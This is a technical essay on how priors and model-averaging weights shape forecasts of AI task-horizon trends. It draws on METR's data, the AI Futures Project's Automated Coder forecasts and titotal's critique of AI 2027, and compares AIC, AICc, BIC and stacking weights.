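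The number of models also limits how far the data can override a prior. Moss let the AI coding tools Codex and Claude Code choose the priors, judged them reasonable and did no sensitivity analysis, expecting the priors to have little effect with so much data. That expectation is fair for the difficulty of a task that every model has attempted several times. It is much less safe for the curvature of the trend, which depends on at most 18 model abilities, and it was wrong for the singularity date, which the prior alone determined.

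## The AI Futures forecasts: when the prior on the growth rate decides the answer

A handful of models can't easily override a confident prior about the growth rate. For a straight-line trend, a short formula shows how far the prior moves the answer. Suppose a forecaster's prior for the growth rate is normal, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the data give an estimate $\hat b$ with a known standard error SE. The posterior mean is

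$$w\,m + (1-w)\,\hat b , \qquad w = \frac{1/\sigma^2}{1/\sigma^2 + 1/\mathrm{SE}^2} .$$

Statisticians call the inverse of a variance its precision, so this is a precision-weighted average of prior and data.

The seven-model series gives 2.65 doublings a year with a standard error of 0.245. The table shows how this estimate changes when combined with priors of different strengths, all centred on 1.75 doublings a year. That rate means a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's original long-run trend. The calculation keeps the height of the line at the average release date fixed and treats the standard error as known, so the intervals use 1.96 standard deviations.

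| Prior standard deviation | Weight on prior | Doubling time (days) | 95% credible interval (days) | Line reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 0% | 138 | 117–169 | Oct 2027 |
| 1.0 | 6% | 141 | 119–172 | Nov 2027 |
| 0.25 | 49% | 166 | 143–196 | May 2028 |
| 0.1 | 86% | 195 | 177–215 | Jan 2029 |

The firmer priors are plausible. METR's bootstrap interval for models since 2019, 166 to 240 days, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.17 doublings a year. A forecaster who used that interval as a prior would give the prior two-thirds of the weight in the resulting estimate.

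The posterior interval narrows even when the prior and the data disagree. Measured in growth rate, its width falls from 0.96 doublings a year with the flat prior to 0.69 and then 0.36 with the two firmest ones. The formula for the posterior variance,

$$\frac{1}{1/\sigma^2 + 1/\mathrm{SE}^2} ,$$

doesn't contain the gap between $m$ and $\hat b$, so a prior that contradicts the data adds as much apparent precision as one that matches it. In the last row, the interval of 177 to 215 days doesn't overlap the flat-prior interval at all. Someone who saw only the posterior might think that seven models had measured the growth rate very precisely.

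### Distributions chosen by judgement

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes some of the best-known forecasts based on METR's trend. The main milestone it forecasts is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading AI company would give up its entire human software staff to keep.

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues simulate when an Automated Coder will arrive. They extend METR's trend in 80% horizons until it reaches the horizon they think an Automated Coder would need. They convert that point into effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. The simulation then calculates when a company would reach that level, allowing for limits on chips and staff and for AI's own help with research. They repeat this many times, drawing the inputs from probability distributions.

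Three inputs describe the horizon trend: the current doubling time, how much easier or harder each successive doubling gets, and the horizon required. The authors acknowledge that only some of the simulation's inputs rest on data and call the rest "intuitive guesses".

These distributions act as priors, but the simulation never updates them with a likelihood. Instead, the forecasters use their judgment to decide how METR's results should affect the present doubling time. A reader therefore can't look up how much weight the data received, although they can in the table above.

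In December 2025 the median for the current doubling time was 5.5 months. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut it to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. They cited the faster trend on METR's new task suite, newer models staying on the fast trend that began in 2024, and further analysis of the existing data points.

Kokotajlo moved from 2.2 to 3.0 doublings a year and Lifland from 2.2 to 2.7, which roughly implies how much weight each gave the new evidence. If that evidence was METR's trend since 2024, with a doubling time of 89 days (4.1 doublings a year), Kokotajlo gave it a weight of about 43% and Lifland about 25%. If it was the trend since 2023, with a doubling time of 131 days (2.8 doublings a year), Lifland gave it about 80% and Kokotajlo's revised rate was higher than the trend itself. Both revisions are defensible, but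 they depend as much on the choice of period as on the data.

Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had also lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

### When each doubling takes less time than the last

The second input has a larger effect on distant dates. Suppose the next doubling takes a time $T$ and each later one takes $r$ times as long as the one before it. Then $n$ doublings take

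$$T\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) = T\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r} .$$

At $r=1$ the total is $nT$, so the horizon grows exponentially. If $r$ is below one, the total never exceeds $T/(1-r)$, and the horizon becomes infinite at that time.

The next table applies the formula to the seven-model series. It starts from the line's value of 297 minutes in November 2025, and the first doubling takes 138 days. The last column uses 125 working years (250,000 hours).

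| Each doubling compared with the last | 167 hours | 2,000 hours | 125 working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter | Mar 2027 | Jul 2027 | Sep 2027 |
| 10% shorter | Jun 2027 | Feb 2028 | Dec 2028 |
| Same length | Oct 2027 | Mar 2029 | Oct 2031 |
| 10% longer | Mar 2028 | Sep 2030 | Nov 2038 |

All of these rows are consistent with the data from the seven models, because the 95% interval from the quadratic fit in the previous section corresponds to an $r$ of roughly 0.7 to 1.1. Across that range, the one-month date moves by about a year and the 125-year date by more than a decade.

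METR's January post on the measure's limits also notes that one input to the AI Futures simulation, which the project calls the doubling difficulty growth factor, can by itself move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on it. In a similar test in the December post, Kokotajlo switched his own settings to pure exponential growth, which delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. When he also used a doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030.

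When growth accelerates, the required horizon matters less. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 42 minutes, with $r=0.9$, cutting the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings a three-year horizon forward by 11 months. Lowering the requirement to one year then brings the date forward by only two more months. This calculation leaves out AI's help with research, but it suggests that most of the change in Kokotajlo's date came from the doubling time.

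In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead called the disagreement over this input one of the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds forecasts based on company revenue and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. They give uplift the most weight. The update's text gives no new horizon doubling time, and as of late November the AI Futures Project's blog listed no later timelines update.

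Forecasts based on uplift also depend on judgement. Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2 for present uplift, 20 for the uplift from an Automated Coder, and five months for the doubling time of uplift minus one. Uplift minus one must therefore double 4.2 times, which takes 21 months and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Evidence on present uplift varies widely. A METR study gives 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is biased low, while a survey of Anthropic's own staff gives an average of 4. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, would delay the date to spring 2030.

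### titotal's critique of the earlier forecast

The dispute over these inputs began with the original *AI 2027* timelines forecast of April 2025. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal examined its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. In the forecast's simpler version, the 80% horizon started at 15 minutes and the doubling time had a median of 4.5 months. Each forecaster gave about 40% probability to exponential growth and 40% to a curve in which every doubling took 10% less time than the last.

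titotal's main objection was that the forecasters had fixed the 10% figure, with no uncertainty and little justification, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the forecast. With $r=0.9$, the horizon becomes infinite after ten initial doubling times, or 45 months, whatever horizon the curve starts from. A Reddit user showed how little the starting point mattered by changing it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulated arrival dates still peaked in mid-2026, though their median was 2035.

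titotal then fitted two accelerating curves with three parameters each to METR's 11 data points. One used the forecast's own formula and the other added a squared term to the exponent. The fits were almost indistinguishable, but by 2030 one curve had reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves that each arguably fit the data, given a plausible reason for ignoring some of the points, put superhuman coding anywhere from less than a year away to never.

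The forecast also assumed that AI was speeding up AI research. When titotal ran that part backwards in time, it implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Nikola Jurkovic, one of the forecasters, had estimated the actual benefit from AI tools at 3% to 30%.

Lifland replied in a comment for himself and Kokotajlo. He accepted several corrections, dropped one argument for acceleration, agreed that a graph they had publicized did not represent the simulation well, and awarded titotal $500. By then he had released a version with uncertainty around the 10% figure.

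He disagreed on the main point, arguing that a forecast can't feasibly include all the factors that matter and also have every part tested against data. He conceded that the choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary, but found titotal's alternative less plausible. He added that even someone confident that horizons have no built-in acceleration should give superhuman coders by the end of 2027 more than a 10% chance if they accept the rest of the forecast.

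A third-party review, *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, found that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. This objection is fair for inputs meant to describe conditions that haven't occurred yet, but it doesn't excuse leaving out uncertainty about an input that nobody can measure, or using a formula that contradicts the forecaster's own view of the recent past.

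The project's later work supports part of the criticism. The December 2025 simulation forecast full coding automation three to five years later than the original had, mainly because the authors had changed how they modelled AI's contribution to research. They say these changes shifted their views more than the new evidence did.

### Why leaving the input out doesn't help

An exponential forecast also has a prior on acceleration, because it fixes $r$ at exactly one. titotal criticized fixing $r$ at 0.9, but fixing it at one allows for no more uncertainty. Someone who chooses an exponential because the data don't show acceleration is treating weak evidence against acceleration as proof.

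Other analyses of METR's data also leave the question open. Moss's four curves fitted about equally well, while Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue for an inflection point in the same data. When the data can't determine an important input, giving it a distribution at least carries the uncertainty into the milestone date, and readers can substitute their own distribution.

The theoretical case for an $r$ below one is that an AI may eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. Its horizon would then be infinite, so the trend would at some point have to rise faster than any exponential. Lifland adds that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year ones should take less new skill than going from one-day tasks to ten-day ones.

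However, METR measures whether an AI succeeds at a task, not whether it does better than a person. If success keeps falling as tasks get longer, the horizon stays finite even for an AI that always beats people. titotal also doubts that longer tasks get easier for AI, because far fewer examples of them exist to train on. Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, we can infer little from that about the next few doublings. These arguments support a wide distribution for $r$ that includes 1, rather than a narrow distribution centred below 1.

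### Tests to ask for

Forecasters can check a prior before using any data by simulating histories from it and examining them, which is called a prior predictive check. The *AI 2027* forecast gave the initial doubling time an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. On the accelerating curve, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the initial doubling time, which gives an 80% interval of 25 to 90 months. Before any allowance for AI's help with research, only one accelerating history in ten would still have a finite horizon after seven and a half years. A forecaster who found that too confident could have widened the prior before publishing.

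Plotting the prior and the posterior together shows how much the data contributed. In the first table, a prior standard deviation of 1.0 falls to 0.24 in the posterior, so most of the information came from the seven models. A prior standard deviation of 0.1 falls only to 0.093. If the two curves coincide, as they did for Moss's singularity date, the interval just repeats the prior.

The plot can also reveal a conflict. To measure it, divide the distance between the estimate and the prior mean by the standard deviation that the prior predicts for the estimate:

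$$z = \frac{\hat b - m}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \mathrm{SE}^2}} .$$

For prior standard deviations of 1.0, 0.25 and 0.1, this value is 0.9, 2.6 and 3.4 respectively. If the prior is right, values at least that large would occur 38%, 1% and less than 0.1% of the time. With only seven points, the standard error is uncertain, and allowing for that raises the last two percentages to roughly 2% and 1%. The two narrower priors are still hard to reconcile with the series.

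A conflict between the prior and the data doesn't show which is wrong. The prior of 1.75 reflects growth since 2019 on METR's older task suite, while the seven models all came out in 2023 or later and METR scored them on its newer suite. If growth sped up in 2024, a weighted average of the old and new rates describes neither period, and a trend that lets the rate change would be more useful.

Refitting with a different prior shows how much the forecast date depends on the prior. Someone who trusts the trend since 2024 could centre it on 4.1 doublings a year instead of 1.75. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the line then reaches 167 hours in March 2027, 14 months earlier than under the original prior. With a standard deviation of 1.0, the two dates are less than two months apart. Readers can't see this dependence from a single published date, so forecasters should give results under at least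 two priors that informed people hold.

### Counting the same models twice

The weighted average assumes that the prior is independent of the data. If a forecaster takes the prior from an earlier fit to the same models, those models count twice. In the extreme case, using the seven-model estimate as a prior for the same seven models doubles the precision without adding any data. The standard error falls from 0.245 to 0.173 doublings a year, and the interval shrinks from 117–169 days to 122–158 days.

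Both priors in the last comparison have this problem to some extent. METR's trend since 2024 includes models from the seven-model series, and its original long-run trend includes both GPT-4 versions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To avoid the problem, a prior would have to use only models outside the series, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Otherwise it is better to fit all the models together. Using the AI Futures median of four months as a prior when fitting METR's current horizons would repeat the mistake, because all three reasons for that revision came from METR's data.

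A forecast can also count evidence twice without a formal prior. The more elaborate version of the *AI 2027* forecast shortened the doubling time at a future starting point, partly to allow for acceleration before then. titotal pointed out that it applied the shorter time to every curve, including the exponential one, whose doubling time is constant by definition. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 affected Kokotajlo's date through both the faster trend and the lower required horizon. Both revisions may be reasonable if his impression of the model rested on more than its measured horizon, but they weren't independent.

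Agreement between methods may also reflect the choice of inputs. In August, Kokotajlo took some extra confidence from the fact that forecasts based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, but he had chosen the inputs to all three himself. The August update acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views, though they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland did look at the results of the simpler uplift forecast before setting his uplift inputs. The agreement would be stronger evidence if a different person had chosen the inputs for each method without seeing the others' dates.

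## Averaging over trend shapes and where the weights come from

A forecaster who can't tell which trend shape is right can use model averaging, which combines forecasts from several shapes using weights that add up to one. The combined interval includes the disagreement between the shapes, which each shape's own interval leaves out. But the weights can depend heavily on the formula used to calculate them. For the seven-model series, standard formulas give the same curve anywhere from under 1% to 74% of the weight.

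### Variance within shapes and between them

Suppose trend shape $k$ has weight $w_k$ and puts the milestone date at a mean of $m_k$ with variance $v_k$. The averaged forecast has mean $\bar m = \sum_k w_k m_k$ and variance

$$\sum_k w_k v_k \;+\; \sum_k w_k (m_k-\bar m)^2 .$$

The first sum is the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew which shape was right. The second measures how much the shapes' estimates differ.

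Moss's dates for a one-month horizon, from *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, show how large the second term can be. Each standard deviation in the table is the width of the 95% interval divided by 3.92, which assumes the posterior is roughly normal, and each shape has a weight of one third.

| Trend shape | Mean date | Width of 95% interval (months) | Standard deviation (months) | Distance from averaged date (months) |
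|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential horizons) | Sep 2028 | 14 | 3.6 | +6 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | 19 | 4.8 | −4 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | 20 | 5.1 | −2 |

The averaged date is March 2028. The variance within shapes is 20.8 squared months and the variance between them is 18.7, so differences between shapes account for 47% of the total. The overall standard deviation is 6.3 months, which gives a 95% interval from March 2027 to March 2029. That interval is about 25 months wide, compared with 14 months for the exponential alone.

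The mixture of three normal curves isn't normal. Its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are 23 months apart, so the shortcut's interval is slightly too wide here.

For the 125-year horizon, the same calculation gives an interval about 67 months wide, compared with 28 months for the exponential, and differences between trend shapes account for 62% of the variance. The approximation is less accurate at this horizon because the posteriors are skewed.

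These figures leave out Moss's saturating curve, which almost never reaches the threshold. If it gets a quarter of the weight, the variance of the date is undefined and the 95% interval has no upper bound. The median moves from March to June 2028. A forecaster who includes such a shape should publish the median and the probability that the milestone is never reached, because a mean and standard deviation can only be calculated by excluding the cases where that happens.

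The forecast date also depends on whether the forecaster averages the dates or the curves. The line through the seven-model series reaches 167 hours in late October 2027, and the best-fitting quadratic reaches it in early November 2026. The average of those two dates is late April 2027. Averaging the two curves' log horizons on each day gives a curve that reaches 167 hours in late February 2027. Averaging the dates is the right choice for an interval on the date, because it treats one of the two shapes as true, while averaging the curves creates a third shape that nobody proposed.

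### Judgement and equal weights

The simplest source of weights is the forecaster's opinion. Moss gives the example of someone who believes growth is faster than exponential but has no preference between the quadratic and the power law, and so weights them 50–50. For the 125-year horizon at 50% success, those weights give an average date of March 2030. Adding the exponential with a third of the weight moves the average to December 2030.

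The original *AI 2027* timelines forecast published such weights, with about 40% on exponential growth and about 40% on doublings that each take 10% less time than the last. At the forecast's median doubling time, and ignoring AI's help with research, the time horizon grows from its starting value to one working month in 42 months under exponential growth and 28 months under the accelerating curve. Reaching 125 working years takes 90 months and 39 months, respectively.

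The weights matter less in that forecast than this gap suggests, because the doubling time was so uncertain. Moving from the middle of its 80% interval to either end roughly doubled or halved every wait. If the doubling time is lognormal and the two curves get equal weight, the choice of curve accounts for only about 14% of the variance in the logarithm of the wait for a working month, and about 40% for 125 working years.

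Weights set by judgement can reflect things the fitted data don't contain, such as limits on chip supply. But readers can check them only by substituting their own, so a forecast that uses them should give the date under each trend shape as well as the average.

The effect of equal weights depends on which shapes the forecaster lists. Two of the three shapes in the table accelerate, so equal weights put two thirds of the weight on acceleration. Giving half the weight to the exponential and a quarter to each accelerating curve moves the averaged one-month date from March to about the start of May 2028 and leaves the interval's width almost unchanged, so the list hardly matters here. It would matter more if the forecaster added four more accelerating curves, all nearly alike, and kept the weights equal.

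### AIC, BIC and the small-sample correction

Information criteria derive weights from how well each shape fits, less a penalty for its parameters. For a least-squares fit with $n$ points, $k$ parameters and residual sum of squares RSS,

$$\text{AIC} = n\ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + 2k, \qquad \text{BIC} = n\ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + k\ln n ,$$

$$\text{AICc} = \text{AIC} + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}.$$

Lower scores are better. Each shape's weight is proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac12\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is its score minus the lowest score on the list.

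Akaike's information criterion (AIC) estimates how well a fit would predict new data from the same source, and it relies on a large sample. AICc corrects AIC for small samples, using a formula derived for regression with normal errors. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates the probability that a trend shape is the true one. It assumes that the candidates include the true shape and that the prior for its parameters carries about as much information as a single observation. In this form, all three criteria assume independent errors.

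For the seven-model series, a line has three parameters (intercept, slope and scatter) and a quadratic has four. The quadratic cuts the residual sum of squares from 1.79 to 1.00. That improvement is worth

$$7\,\ln\frac{1.788}{1.005} = 4.03$$

points. Against it stands the charge for one more parameter, which is 2 points under AIC and $\ln 7 = 1.95$ under BIC. The quadratic therefore comes out about 2 points ahead on both, and gets 73% of the weight from AIC and 74% from BIC. (BIC is usually the stricter of the two, but that needs at least eight observations.)

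AICc adds 8 points to the line's AIC score and 20 to the quadratic's. Together with the 2 points AIC already adds per parameter, this makes the total penalty for the quadratic's extra parameter 14 points. The quadratic's final score is 10 points worse than the line's, so it gets 0.7% of the weight.

So the averaged date is early February 2027 under AIC and late October 2027 under AICc. The difference comes entirely from the penalty, since both averages use the same seven points and the same two curves. The quadratic would have to bring the residual sum of squares below 0.24 to get half the weight under AICc, which would put each AI model typically within about 14% of the curve. A measured series of horizons is unlikely to be that smooth, because METR's intervals on single horizons span a factor of two in either direction.

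Some analysts don't count the scatter as a parameter, which raises the quadratic's AICc weight from 0.7% to 18.5%. AIC and BIC weights don't change, because leaving the scatter out lowers $k$ by one for both curves. The derivation of AICc counts the scatter, so 0.7% is the correct weight.

This problem shrinks as the number of models grows. The AICc penalty for the quadratic's extra parameter falls from 14 points to 4.7 with 12 models and 3.2 with 20, where it is close to BIC's 3.0. With five models, AICc is undefined for a quadratic because $n-k-1$ is zero.

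AICc is the best justified of the three at this sample size. Its 0.7% weight reflects how badly four parameters estimated from seven points would be expected to predict new models released over the same dates. It isn't the probability that growth is accelerating, so a forecaster could accept that the curvature is too poorly measured to use and still think acceleration quite likely.

BIC stands in for a fuller Bayesian calculation. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, set out the standard form, in which shape $M_k$ has weight

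$$p(M_k \mid y) = \frac{p(y\mid M_k)\,p(M_k)}{\sum_j p(y\mid M_j)\,p(M_j)}, \qquad p(y\mid M_k) = \int p(y\mid\theta_k, M_k)\,p(\theta_k\mid M_k)\,d\theta_k .$$

The second expression is the marginal likelihood, the average probability of the data over the prior for the shape's parameters $\theta_k$. A wide prior lowers this average by including many parameter values that fit badly. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter whose estimate is likely to lie between −1 and 1. A normal prior with a scale of 10 is practically flat over that range, so raising the scale to 100 leaves the fitted curve unchanged, but it divides the probability of that shape by about ten.

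If a marginal likelihood gave the quadratic the same 74% weight as BIC in the seven-model series, making an already wide prior on the curvature ten times wider would reduce that weight to 22%, and making it a hundred times wider would reduce it to 3%. Someone who chose a deliberately vague prior to be neutral about acceleration would in effect have ruled acceleration out.

### Weights from held-out predictions

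Stacking chooses weights by how well the combination predicts observations that the fits haven't seen. It takes the leave-one-out probabilities that ELPD-LOO uses and finds the weights that maximize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_k w_k\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k),$$

with no weight below zero and a total of one. An older version works with point predictions and minimizes the squared error of their weighted average.

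Stacking weights set how much each shape contributes to a combined prediction, not how likely each shape is to be true. Yao and colleagues compare stacking with Bayesian model averaging using data from a normal distribution centred on 3.4 and eight candidates centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As data accumulate, Bayesian model averaging puts all its weight on the candidate at 3, although that candidate is wrong, whereas stacking keeps a mixture and predicts better except in extremely small samples. Adding a second copy of the candidate at 4 doubles the total weight that Bayesian averaging gives it but leaves stacking's predictions unchanged. This makes stacking attractive when several curves on the list accelerate in nearly the same way.

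Yao and colleagues found that stacking was unstable when data were very scarce, and that leave-one-out scores were unreliable with fewer than about five observations per parameter. By that rule, a quadratic trend needs about 20 AI models.

With seven models, stacking of point predictions gives the quadratic 8% of the weight, and stacking of predictive densities gives it 68%. The main reason for the difference is GPT-4 0314. When both curves are fitted to the other six models, its log horizon is 2.0 doublings above the line and 2.3 above the quadratic, so the line has the smaller squared error. But the line's 95% prediction interval extends only 1.2 doublings each way, and the quadratic's extends 2.6. GPT-4 0314 therefore falls outside the line's interval but inside the quadratic's, and the log score used in stacking densities penalizes the line heavily for that.

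| Source of weights, seven-model series | Weight on quadratic | Averaged date for 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| AICc | 0.7% | late Oct 2027 |
| Stacking, point predictions | 8% | late Sep 2027 |
| Equal weights | 50% | late Apr 2027 |
| Stacking, predictive densities | 68% | late Feb 2027 |
| AIC | 73% | early Feb 2027 |
| BIC | 74% | early Feb 2027 |

Neither stacking weight is stable. Removing just one of the seven held-out predictions can put the density-based weight as low as 33% (without GPT-4 0314) or as high as 100% (without Claude Opus 4.5).

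The standard error of the score difference shows the same problem more directly. The quadratic's summed log score is 0.75 points higher than the line's, but the usual standard error of that difference, calculated from the spread of the differences for individual observations, is 2.4 points. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues, 2020) shows that standard errors calculated this way are often too small. The individual differences aren't independent, since every observation helps to fit the curves that predict all the others, and no estimator of the variance is unbiased in general.

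Sivula and colleagues identify three situations in which the comparison is unreliable: the candidates make similar predictions, the candidates are all misspecified, with outliers that none of them captures, or the data set is small. A line and a quadratic fitted to a few AI models can easily meet all three conditions. In one experiment they simulated 2,000 data sets of 128 observations and compared two regressions, one of which contained the other as a special case. When the two predicted about equally well, the estimated difference had a strong negative correlation with the true one, so the data sets on which the score most favoured one regression tended to be those on which its real advantage was smallest. They also show that in some situations the skewed errors behind this problem persist however large the sample is.

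This matters for weighting Moss's four curves by their leave-one-out scores, which are nearly equal. A common shortcut makes each weight proportional to the exponential of the score, so the largest gap, about 6 points, would become odds of about 400 to 1. Yao and colleagues recommend resampling the score's individual terms to pull such weights away from zero and one, but they found that stacking still performed better.

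### Whether averaged intervals contain the truth

The case for averaging is largely that it improves predictions. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) argue in *Bayesian model averaging* that analysts become overconfident when they select one equation and treat it as if it had generated the data. They report that averaging predicted new data better in their examples.

David Draper, in a comment printed with the paper, was less impressed by the gains. In a medical example, 81% of the patients whom averaging classed as high risk died, compared with 75% and 72% for two methods that select a single equation, and each rate had a standard error of 5 or 6 percentage points. Draper also reanalysed the paper's body-fat data, which covered 251 people and 13 predictors. An ordinary regression on all 13 gave nominal 90% prediction intervals that contained 86.4% of new cases, which was better than the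 standard selection methods but no better than averaging. On a simulated data set ten times as large, the regression's intervals contained 89.2%. He suggested that the gain from averaging depends mainly on the ratio of observations to predictors.

A trend fitted to seven models has about two observations per parameter, so averaging over trend shapes should matter a great deal. But having so little data also makes the weights nearly arbitrary, as the table above shows.

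Outside Bayesian statistics, the best-known averaged interval comes from Buckland, Burnham and Augustin, who in 1997 proposed taking the weighted average estimate plus or minus 1.96 times

$$\sum_k w_k\sqrt{v_k + (m_k-\bar m)^2}\,.$$

For Moss's three dates this standard error is 6.2 months, close to the 6.3 from the variance formula. The theory behind the interval is weak, however. Hjort and Claeskens showed in 2003 that the averaged estimate doesn't have the normal distribution the interval assumes, even in large samples, because the weights depend on the same data as the estimates. Their corrected interval is essentially the same as the one from fitting the largest candidate alone.

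In some cases, model averaging has performed better in simulations than the theory suggests. Fletcher and Dillingham (2011), in *Model-averaged confidence intervals for factorial experiments*, compared three approaches for experiments that vary several factors at once. Selecting one best equation gave narrow intervals with poor coverage, and the full equation with every interaction gave exactly the right coverage. Averaging was a compromise between the two, with good coverage.

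Fletcher and Turek then proposed averaging the procedures that build the intervals instead of the estimates. One version sets each end of the interval so that the weighted average of the separate fits' error rates there is 2.5%. For Moss's dates, this gives the same 23-month interval as the mixture's percentiles. Another version averages profile likelihoods. *Fletcher-Turek Model Averaged Profile Likelihood Confidence Intervals* derives the exact coverage of the likelihood version for two linear regressions and finds that it can be well below the stated level. In those cases, an ordinary interval with the same minimum coverage would have been shorter on average. Kabaila, Welsh and Abeysekera, in *Model-Averaged Confidence Intervals*, add that the likelihood version can do worse than selecting one regression and computing the interval as if no selection had taken place. They also study two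 regressions, one nested in the other, as a line is nested in a quadratic.

The quadratic is the largest fit, so its interval may be the safe choice for coverage. For the seven-model series, an adaptation of Fieller's method gives a 95% interval that starts in mid-May 2026 and has no end date, because the data are consistent with a curve that bends downwards. This interval reflects the uncertainty about curvature, but it is useless for planning. Averaging gives a narrower interval only because the weights add information that the seven points don't contain.

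### METR's case for a single exponential

Kwa and colleagues considered curves with more parameters but kept a two-parameter exponential, which already fit their 12 frontier models with an $R^2$ of at least 0.96. They argued that adding parameters would be more likely to overfit than to improve the forecast.

One alternative to an exponential trend is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. It includes the ordinary exponential as a limiting case, so it can always fit at least as well. Another is a logistic curve, but it is essentially impossible to predict when or whether a plateau will come until growth shows some sign of levelling off. A third is a random process that can run off to infinity, such as one that the economist David Roodman fitted to economic history. These processes often give very wide uncertainty ranges.

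The overfitting argument is sound for a central estimate. In the seven-model series, the line predicts held-out models slightly better than the quadratic, and it also has a lower AICc. A high $R^2$ adds little to the argument, though, since almost any smooth rising curve has one, and here it is 0.96 for the line and 0.98 for the quadratic.

The argument works less well for an interval, because fitting only an exponential gives that shape a weight of one. Kwa and colleagues partly concede this, writing that large uncertainty may be appropriate in a prediction interval for a long-term forecast. They discuss the factors that could change the trend but don't quantify them, which they considered beyond the scope of their paper.

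Their discussion gives reasons to doubt a weight of one. They think it likely that AI will automate much AI research once frontier horizons reach tens of hours, which would shorten the wait for one-month tasks. They also expect limits on computing power to slow growth somewhat. Both effects would begin before the trend line reaches 167 hours, but the 80% interval of about two years includes neither. A reader who accepts their reasoning should therefore widen the interval, but they don't say by how much.

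### Shapes that differ only in the future

No formula based on past fit can weigh possibilities like these. If two trend shapes have the same values on every date that has data, their likelihoods are equal, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Moss's singularity date similarly stayed at its prior. Three versions of the seven-model line show how much this matters.

| Growth rate from January 2027 | Residual sum of squares | Line reaches 167 hours |
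|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 1.79 | late May 2027 |
| Stays the same | 1.79 | late October 2027 |
| Halves | 1.79 | August 2028 |

If the forecaster fixes the date and size of the change in advance, all three have the same number of fitted parameters, so AIC, AICc and BIC give them equal scores. Their held-out predictions are also identical, so all stacking weights perform equally well. The three dates span 15 months, and the only grounds for weighting them are arguments about chips, spending and automated research.

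Averaging also covers only the trend shapes on the list. Moss's four shapes didn't include Korenblit's broken line, for example, so no weighting of them could have represented a single change of pace in 2024 followed by steady growth. Yao and colleagues note that when the true process isn't on the list, more data push all the weight in Bayesian averaging towards the closest candidate, so the variance between shapes shrinks to zero even though every shape is wrong.

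Stacking avoids that collapse, but it shares the underlying limit that a weighted mixture can't reproduce a truth that arises in some other way. Yao and colleagues make this point themselves, and Yoo (2018) stresses it in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*. For AI trends, the difficult case is a path that follows one shape and then another. For example, horizons might accelerate for two years as AI speeds up research and then slow as computing power runs short. A mixture of "always accelerates" and "levels off" doesn't contain this path, and may give the wrong probability to every date along it.

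Yao and colleagues prefer one larger statistical model that contains the separate ones as special cases. In the AI Futures simulation, the ratio $r$ between successive doubling times combines steady growth, acceleration and slowing in this way. A distribution for $r$ replaces the three weights and also covers the cases between those trend shapes. It still leaves out trends that switch between acceleration and slowing.

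A forecaster can reserve some weight for trend shapes that nobody has listed, but this lowers the coverage an interval can guarantee. With 10% reserved, a range that contains 95% of the listed shapes' combined probability is certain to contain only 85.5% of the total. How much more it contains depends on where the unlisted trends go.
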